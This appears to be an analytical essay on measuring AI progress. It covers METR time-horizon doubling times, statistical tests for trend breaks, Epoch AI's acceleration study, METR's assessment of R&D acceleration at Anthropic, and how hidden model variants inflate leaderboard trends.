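A short window is appropriate when older data come from a different regime. Both sides of the dispute over the warming pause started their baseline in 1972, although temperature records go back to the nineteenth century. This was reasonable because an analysis that searched the whole record for changes in the trend found a change around 1970 in all five major datasets.

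Estimating the current growth rate also requires recent data, but a shorter window does not always give a better estimate. If the growth rate across the same 24 models had changed just as the last six began to appear, a line fitted to all 24 would reflect only about 13% of the change. A line fitted to the last six would reflect all of it, but its slope would be eight times as noisy. If the doubling time had been six months before the change, the short line would have the smaller average squared error only if the new doubling time were below about 4.3 months or above about 10. For smaller changes, the long line would estimate the current rate better, even though it includes models from before the change.

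Less noise or a larger change would favour the short window, so an analyst can work out a sensible length before looking at the slopes. HadCRUT4 rose by 0.003 °C a year from 2001 to 2014, and that figure is enough for someone who only wants to know how much warming occurred in those years. But the claim that warming had slowed compares two rates, so it needs a formal test for a trend break that allows for the choice of dates.

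## How much do METR's doubling times depend on the window and the task suite?

METR's time horizons are an unusually good test case because METR publishes its data and has measured many of the same models on two versions of its task suite. The old suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR removed 15 of them, revised 53 and added 73 new ones, for a total of 228. The table gives the doubling times on both suites, with 95% intervals where METR published them. A doubling time of d days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/d) per year.

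| Start of window | Old suite | New suite | Growth per year, old and new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 and 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 4.6 and 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 and 17 times |

Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by 44% on the old suite and 55% on the new one. Switching suites shortens it by about 20% for the two later windows and not at all for the longest one. The start date changes the doubling time more than twice as much as the suite does. Some of the difference between windows may be a real speed-up, since they cover different years. The two suites cover the same years, so the gap between them comes from how METR measured the models and which models it included.

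### Why the new suite steepened the recent trend

Much of the change comes from a sharp drop in the horizons of two GPT-4 versions, though the horizons of recent models rose, Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. For the trend line that starts in 2019, the GPT-4 models are near the average release date, so lowering their horizons barely changes the slope. For the line that starts in 2023, they are the earliest models and have the most effect on the slope, so lowering their horizons makes the line steeper.

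The agreement at 196 days is also partly due to shared data. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it used their old estimates in both trend lines. These are the earliest models, and they strongly affect the slope.

From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. Most of the extra 0.8 doublings come from the new suite's lower estimate for GPT-4. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new suite. The doubling time is about 21% shorter, but that means 26% more doublings per year.

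METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate. For example, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old tasks and software to 5 minutes with the new ones, but either change alone lowers it to about 6 minutes. For the other two models that METR ran on the new tasks with both the old and new software, the choice of software made almost no difference.

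The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old interval, but METR warns against reading much into this. The interval estimates the range of doubling times that an entirely different set of tasks might give, whereas 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks come from the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them, though it considers the new suite better overall.

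The lines are also fitted to different models. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, and the number of state-of-the-art models fell from 17 to 11. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each set a record on the old suite but had no new estimate in January. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the new chart in early February. Leaving models out can affect the doubling time as much as changing the tasks. On the old suite, a line through the six record-setting models from o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November has a doubling time of 161 days. Without the three that lacked January estimates, it is 137 days.

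### Modelling choices move horizons more than doubling times

The logistic curve that METR fits to each model's results predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail these tasks, and a steep curve gives those failures a probability near zero, so fitting them flattens the whole curve. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, because the suite has few long tasks that would lower the estimate.

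Oddly, this means that better results on easy tasks can lower a model's horizon. METR reported in a March 2026 research note that when it changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's own code added to the problem. It included a penalty for steep curves, a technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of early models less. The note also tried other reasonable choices:

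| Choice | Effect on 50% horizons |
| --- | --- |
| A different curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Private tasks only | Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, most others change by 5 to 10% |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10 to 15% |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | The best models might fall by about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

The last correction is for regression to the mean. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models that solve those tasks.

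The 40% drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks whose solutions are public. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5, and its score on one was 100%, up from 0%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate. METR cites the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

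Doubling times change much less than the horizons themselves. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope, and an error in only the newest model's horizon is spread over all the doublings before it. Horizons grew 64-fold, or six doublings, from GPT-4o (5 minutes) to Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% removes 0.32 of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time measured between those two models by about 6%. A 40% cut would lengthen it by 14%. The trend line from 2019 spans about 13 doublings, so the effects on it would be roughly half as large.

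This arithmetic helps explain why doubling times barely changed when ErnestScribbler varied the human completion times. The horizons changed far more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. If they did, METR's times for those tasks would be too short, the horizons of recent models would be too low, and growth would be faster than the chart shows. The errors in task lengths that METR discusses have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

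### Did the fast trend hold on later models?

The idea that growth sped up in 2024 predates the new suite. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January revision, METR's original report suggested that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this. The post treats the revision as confirmation, but a trend line that starts in 2024 still includes the models that first suggested the speed-up, so only models released after the March 2025 report can test it.

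Splitting the period at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last model before the report, separates the old evidence from the new. These doubling times use only the horizons and release dates of the models at either end:

| Stretch | Old suite | New suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (May 2024 to February 2025) | 110 days | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 115 days | 113 days |

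In the later period, horizons doubled in a little under four months on both suites, within the report's suggested range. If horizons had followed the 196-day trend after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.5 would have reached about 157 minutes on the new suite. METR measured 320 minutes, with an interval entirely above 157. Growth was faster than the long-run trend, as the six points had suggested, at least for the next nine months.

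But they do not support the 89-day figure. Growth is faster on the new suite than on the old one only in the earlier period, mainly because GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 5.

That part of the scale is also the least certain, because tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's data, horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed the most, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

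Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost coincided with the horizons on METR's chart, because METR's curve uses a model's results across the entire suite and so mostly smooths over the flat stretch. The models of 2024 therefore probably did improve on these tasks as quickly as on METR's chart, even if "from 5 minutes to an hour" describes the improvement poorly.

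A comparison of two end points is fragile, however. Only seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI released o3, which had twice the horizon on the new suite. A line that starts with o3 is therefore much flatter:

| Models in the line | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 (new suite) | 158 days |
| The same three and Opus 4.6 | 122 days |
| The same four, with only private tasks for Opus 4.6 | 163 days |

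Adding one more model shortens the doubling time by more than a month, and leaving out that model's public tasks lengthens it again by about as much. (The last two rows mix estimates from before and after the regularization fix, but lowering the older estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 20% would change the middle figure by only a few days.) The six record-setting models on the old suite gave a doubling time of 161 days, with a 95% interval of 94 to 565 days, which includes both the trend from 2019 and the much faster one from 2024.

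All these estimates for later models lie between 113 and 163 days, as does ryan_greenblatt's earlier figure of 135 days for 2025. The doubling time after the original report was probably between 89 and 196 days, and the data don't support a much more precise estimate.

### When models outgrow the suite

More data should eventually separate a doubling time of 89 days from one of 196, but the suite ran out of hard tasks before that happened, since it contains none longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The January revision increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and made the estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise. The upper end of its interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

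The improvement lasted less than a month. METR tested Opus 4.6 in February, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which the model solved 14 at least some of the time. When a model can solve most of the hardest tasks, the suite has few left that could show the upper limit of its ability.

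Opus 4.6 appeared about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Projected forward from Opus 4.5, the trends from 2019, 2023 and 2024 predict horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9.5 hours for Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours is above all three predictions, but the estimate's interval includes them. With private tasks only, the estimate is 7.2 hours, almost exactly what the slowest trend predicts.

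Waiting longer would not have made the two trends much easier to tell apart. The trend from 2024 reaches 16 hours less than five months after Opus 4.5, and METR calls its measurements above that point unreliable. The trend from 2019 is at almost 9 hours by then. The two predictions still differ by less than a factor of two, which is smaller than the uncertainty about a single model of that strength.

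Saturation also affects which models an analyst should include. Suppose two companies release models in the same month, one with a true horizon of 12 hours and the other with a true horizon of 30 hours. An analyst who drops every point above 16 hours keeps the weaker model and loses the stronger one, and this selection alone bends the trend line down. It is safer to end the window when the first model passes 16 hours and exclude every later release, including models that score lower.

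METR says it publishes a horizon for any public model it has tested once it has an estimate it can stand behind. This policy doesn't favour high or low scores as long as the suite can measure every model, but it might near the suite's ceiling, because the strongest models are the hardest to estimate. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, along with the warning about 16 hours. That was still the latest addition in an August copy of the page, which had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritise tests used to assess the risks of autonomous AI. The chart doesn't show whether the missing models would have steepened or flattened the trend.

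In November 2026 METR extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgment. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

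Newsroom America also writes that task lengths on the original plot doubled every four months. That is close to the 131 days METR found on the January suite for the window from 2023 on. METR's headline figure in March 2025, for the window from 2019, was seven months. A reader who compares a newer doubling time with four months will see much less acceleration than one who compares it with seven.

The new tasks raise the ceiling, but they also create another benchmark snapshot. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relation between human time and difficulty for AI may differ on longer tasks. If difficulty rises slowly between, say, 30 and 100 hours, horizons will rise quickly as models cross that range, much as they can between 2 and 30 minutes. If it rises steeply, the same rate of improvement will look like a slowdown. METR can partly check for a break at the join by running older models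 on the new tasks, as it did in January, but most older models will fail nearly all the long ones, so their results will show little about how hard those tasks are relative to each other.

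## Has AI progress sped up, and how can a claimed break be tested?

AI progress very probably sped up in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The evidence for a second speed-up, at Anthropic since late 2025, is harder to judge because outsiders can't check most of it. For each claim, statistical tests can help determine whether and when the slope changed, but explaining why it changed requires other evidence.

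### Testing a date fixed in advance

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published what became the standard test for a trend break at a known date. The analyst fits one line to the whole series and adds up the squared distances between the points and the line, which gives S. Separate lines before and after the date give S₁ and S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better than noise alone would explain. For n points,

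F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

The 2 is the number of extra parameters, a second level and a second slope. We subtract 4 from n because the two lines have four parameters in total.

Public data allow such a test for Anthropic. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, 12 Claude models from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) set a company record. METR dates Anthropic's speed-up from October 2025. A line fitted to the seven models before that date rises 13.2 points a year, and a line fitted to the five after it rises 18.5, which is 40% faster. S is 28.6, S₁ is 7.2 and S₂ is 12.2, so F is 1.9. With 12 points and no real change, F would exceed 4.46 only 5% of the time and 1.9 about 21% of the time, so the test does not detect a break.

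But it doesn't rule one out either. The 95% interval for the change in slope runs from a fall of 3 points a year to a rise of 14, which includes both no change and a doubling. The steeper slope also depends heavily on Fable 5. Without it, the later line rises by 14.3 points a year, barely faster than before. (Claude Opus 5 scored almost as high in July, so Fable 5's score was probably not a fluke.)

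A high F would not have proved faster growth, because the test also reacts to a one-off jump after which the old slope resumes.

### Searching for the date

The threshold of 4.46 holds only if the analyst chose the break date without looking at the chart. Someone who sees a bend and tests for a break there has in effect searched for the date with the largest F. In a long series with no break, such a search finds a "significant" break more than 30% of the time, even if only one parameter can change.

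Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to compute the statistic at every possible date and test the largest value. Donald Andrews worked out the thresholds in 1993. If one parameter can change and the search covers the middle 70% of the series, the 5% threshold is 8.68 instead of 3.84, equivalent to a z of 2.95 instead of 1.96. (Andrews first printed 8.85 and corrected the table in 2003.) If both the level and the slope can change, the threshold is 11.72 instead of 5.99. The equivalent F thresholds are half as large.

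Even these thresholds don't fit AI charts well. Andrews derived them for long series whose explanatory variable has no trend, but in a trend line that variable is time. Analysts can instead find a threshold by simulation, much as Rahmstorf and colleagues did for the warming pause. They would generate artificial series with the real release dates and scatter, then take the largest F from each. If the chart shows only record-setting models, the simulation should also generate the models that set no record and then discard them, because selecting records changes the scatter.

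For the 12 Claude models, seven possible break dates leave at least three models on each side. The largest F-statistic is 2.9, for a break between May and August 2025. That is below even the threshold for a single date fixed in advance, so no simulation is necessary.

Some software instead chooses between one line and two with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which for k parameters is

n ln(S/n) + k ln n

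For two lines, S₁ + S₂ replaces S. A lower BIC is better, and the second term penalizes complexity. One line through the Claude models has a BIC of 15.4. Two lines with a break at the best-fitting date have a BIC of 13.8 if k counts only their four parameters, but 16.3 if it also counts the date. BIC therefore favours a break only if the analyst does not count the date as a parameter estimated from the data.

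In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended these methods to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimize the total squared distance, with a minimum number of points between breaks. It then tests whether one break is better than none, two better than one, and so on. A claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2025 implies two breaks, which with 12 models would mean fitting three lines to about four points each.

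### How much data a real break needs

Since the record heat of 2023, climate scientists have asked whether warming has sped up, the opposite of the earlier "pause" question. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu and colleagues (2024) searched four temperature records from 1850 to 2023 for changes in slope and found none after the 1970s in most of them. They also calculated that the warming rate would have had to rise by at least 55% for a surge to be detectable by 2023, so a smaller acceleration could have gone undetected. Foster and Rahmstorf later reduced the noise by removing the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, and found a significant acceleration after about 2015.

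AI scores are much less noisy relative to their trend than British temperatures are. In the British temperature record, the scatter equals about six years of warming. The Claude models' scores scatter around their two trend lines by about 1.6 points, or six weeks of progress.

A break can still take years to confirm. Take the earlier invented developer, whose time horizons double every six months, with a new model every three months and a scatter of 0.75 doublings. After 24 models, growth speeds up. The table shows roughly how many further models an analyst needs for an 80% chance of detecting the change:

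| True speed-up | Date fixed in advance | Date found by searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 12 models (3 years) | 15 models (almost 4 years) |
| 100% | 6 models (1.5 years) | 8 models (2 years) |

The last column uses Andrews's threshold of 2.95, so a simulated threshold would change it somewhat. If the analyst fixes the break date in advance, a doubling of the growth rate takes half as long to confirm as a 40% speed-up.

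### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared how well different curves predict later scores. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric, where y is the score and t is time:

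| Curve | Form |
| --- | --- |
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break, chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

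A curve with more parameters can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and measured the errors. It then added the next data point to the fit, predicted again, and continued to the end of the series. Epoch AI examined errors at several forecast horizons but chose six months ahead as the main one.

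The line fitted to the first seven Claude models illustrates one such step. It predicts 149.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 150.0, and 156.5 for Fable 5, which scored 162.5. All five later models scored higher than predicted, but only Fable 5 fell outside the 95% prediction range.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record at release, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, either by carrying the best score forward or by drawing straight lines between records. Without the straight-line version, a period with more frequent releases could look like one with faster progress.

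Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration under all four treatments. Across those three, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smooth accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual metrics, so the study's evidence is stronger for a speed-up than for a sudden break.

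WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three metrics that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on them directly. Other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

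Cross-validation does not remove every kind of selection. Epoch AI drew up its list of curves in 2026, when everyone already knew that reasoning models had done well, so the reasoning split had an advantage that nobody could have given it in 2023. Later models provide a cleaner test. Lines fitted to Epoch AI's ECI records up to March 2026 predict the next two records as follows:

| Model | Line through all records since 2023 | Line through reasoning models only | Actual score |
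| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 158.5 | 159.4 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 160.2 | 161.1 | 162.5 |

The reasoning line comes closer both times, though by less than a point, and both lines are too low.

### When did the frontier speed up?

Epoch AI's estimates of when AI progress sped up differ by measure. Its analysis of data up to December 2025 put a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in April 2024, after which growth was 90% faster, and one in METR's time horizon in October 2024, after which growth was 40% faster. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, so they can't have caused a break in April.

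Part of the difference may come from how analysts construct the frontier, which is the best score from any company at each date. If every company improves along its own straight line, the frontier follows whichever line is highest, and it can only get steeper, because a company that overtakes another must be improving faster. In Epoch AI's scores, the frontier hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). Meanwhile, Anthropic's best score was rising by about 11 points a year, starting from 119.5. When Anthropic caught up with GPT-4, the frontier began to rise, even though Anthropic had not sped up.

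Revenue shows a similar effect. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold, annualized, in early 2026. Over that time, OpenAI's revenue grew roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Total growth sped up mainly because Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

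The main evidence for a more recent speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also has scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the estimates of how much faster scores have grown since October 2025:

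| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval excludes 1, which would mean no speed-up, but the range of estimates from different analysis choices almost reaches 1. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR. If the October 2025 start date was chosen by looking at the scores, the confidence interval is also too narrow.

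METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR compares the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, describes the baseline as the previous twelve months in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

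The comparison depends on how long a pace must last to count as "sustained". On Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic gained 11.8 points in the eight months from June 2024 to February 2025, a rate of 17 points a year. If eight months is long enough, the rate of 18.5 points a year since October 2025 is hardly a speed-up.

Readers can't settle these questions from METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models or internal systems. The redacted evidence may well support METR's conclusion, but outsiders can't test whether it does.

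### A jump or a steeper slope?

When a developer releases one much larger model, scores can rise unusually fast for a while, but the old slope should then return. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family larger than Opus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in slope, could explain the public models' scores, but argues that this explanation fails once unreleased models are included. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

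In the redrawn charts, dprkay tried combining a jump with a change in slope. This fitted the scores quite well, and the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change by ten weeks, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone, which does not rule out this combination. dprkay guesses that Anthropic is now improving about twice as fast, but that the figure for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5.

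The steeper AECI trend rises by about 29 points a year, up from about 15 earlier. If part of the recent gain was a one-off jump, extending the steeper trend will overstate future gains. dprkay also points out that the error bars are very large and that the apparent bend may be noise that happens to match what people expected. Mowshowitz, however, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

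### One speed-up per company?

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, responded to METR's report with a simpler account. The frontier sped up about twofold in 2024 because OpenAI did, and OpenAI then led the field. Anthropic showed no speed-up at that time but had its own in late 2025, also about twofold, and then took the lead. On this view, neither company has sped up twice, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it once did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause, when it could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.)

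Epoch AI's scores support the part about 2024. OpenAI's best score rose by 2 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to August 2024, jumped by 7.6 points with o1-mini, and then rose by 12.6 points a year until October 2025. The later slope is six times the earlier one, or about three times if the earlier period starts with GPT-3.5 in 2022. Anthropic's best score rose by 11.5 points a year up to October 2024 and by 13.5 in the following year, so it had no comparable break.

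The part about late 2025 is less clear. Separate lines through the record-setting models before and after October 2025 give these slopes:

| Company | Before October 2025 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, from Claude 3 Opus | 13.2 points a year | 18.5 points a year |
| OpenAI, from o1-mini | 12.6 points a year | 18.6 points a year |

OpenAI's slope rose by about as much as Anthropic's, so the public scores do not show that the recent change was specific to Anthropic. Neither change is statistically significant, and the last records in this comparison date from April and June 2026, so later models may reveal a difference between the two companies.

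### What caused it?

A test for a trend break can't show what caused the break, since many things changed at AI companies in the same months. Epoch AI makes this point about 2024, when developers increased reinforcement learning, gave models more computation for each answer, and had them write out their reasoning.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. So nostalgebraist's account of how the speed-up began could still be right, even if AI assistance sustains it now. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continued pace mostly to AI.

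Cotra also works out how much AI would have to help for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and used to account for between a third and a half of progress, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts that speed-up at 2 to 3 times, which means 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Because new ideas also become harder to find, Cotra's estimate for today is about 10 times as much.

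Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The agreement is only weak evidence for the AI explanation, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling.

Future scores could help distinguish the explanations. If reinforcement learning raised Anthropic's slope once, the slope should stay near its new level. If AI research assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, the slope should keep rising, and other companies with similarly capable models should speed up too. To test this, an analyst should write down the baseline, the models to include and the date of the next comparison before the new scores appear.

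## How do benchmark snapshots and unreported runs change apparent progress?

A developer that tests several variants of a model and reports only the best score tends to overstate how good the model is. If the number of variants grows from year to year, the reported trend will also be too steep. Changing the test's setup between two measurements can distort a trend far more.

### The best of several equal variants

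Suppose a test has 625 questions, and a model would get 50% of all such questions right. Luck then gives its measured score a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer tests N variants, all equally good, and publishes the highest score. If their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the published score exceeds the true one by an average of

∫ x N φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

standard deviations. Φ is the normal probability function from the alpha-spending formulas, and φ is the matching density. The formula averages over every value x that the best variant might reach while the other N − 1 stay below it. The result is about 1.5 for ten variants and 2.0 for 27.

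Now suppose the developer releases one model a year, none better than the last, but tests more variants each time:

| Year | Variants tested | Average gain in standard deviations | Average published score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.85 | 51.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 1.54 | 53.1% |
| 4 | 27 | 2.00 | 54.0% |

A trend line through these scores rises by 1.3 points a year. If the developer had tested 27 variants every year, each published score would average 54% and the line would be flat. Testing more variants each year makes the trend steeper, whereas testing a constant number only raises its level. The false growth eventually slows, because increasing the number of variants from 10 to 100 adds 1.0 standard deviations to the expected published score, while increasing it from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.7.

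The same four years of selection would make a doubling time look noticeably shorter. In the earlier invented example, time horizons double every six months and individual models scatter by 0.75 doublings. If all of that scatter is luck, selection adds half a doubling a year, and the doubling time appears to be 4.8 months. Error bars give little protection, because about half the time the usual 95% interval around the best of 27 lies entirely above the true score.

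Real variants of one model are not independent, since they tend to fail the same questions. If the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of five variants on two benchmarks. Across all the questions together it was about 0.9, which would cut the gain from 27 variants to 0.6 standard deviations. But many leaderboards rank models by an average that gives each benchmark equal weight, and the smaller benchmark, with 9% of the questions, contributed 91% of the chance variation in that average. The correlation of the average was only 0.46, so the gain would be about 1.5. (It rose to 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark, rather than single questions, as the unit of chance.)

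Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the gap was not statistically significant even if nobody had tested hidden variants. The top model's lead was significant by an ordinary test. By their simplest method, it would remain significant with 27 hidden variants only if the scores of every pair of variants were correlated at 0.69 or higher. In the paper's scenarios with less similar variants, it would remain significant with only 13 to 17.

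Picking the highest score can also mean picking the wrong model. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a Kaggle machine-learning contest that ranked entries on public and private sets of questions. One entrant's best submission on the private set scored 0.860 there but only 0.844 on the public set. The submission with the best public score, 0.856, was among the worst on the private set.

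### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The figure of 27 comes from a real case. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote: a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested unreleased variants under anonymous labels and published only the score of the one they chose. In the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the one for vision. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

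Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's variants, so they estimated the benefit by simulation. The paper's main text gives a benefit of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points for 10. They also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard in March 2025, submitting the same Cohere model twice under different labels. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

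Noise alone can reverse a ranking. A model with a true score midway between the two identical copies' scores would have beaten one copy and lost to the other. Repeated runs of a fixed benchmark can also reverse a ranking, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. It said that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any provider test as many variants as capacity allows, and that large companies test more because they develop more models. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and that this spread determined the result. In Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of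 about 11 points.

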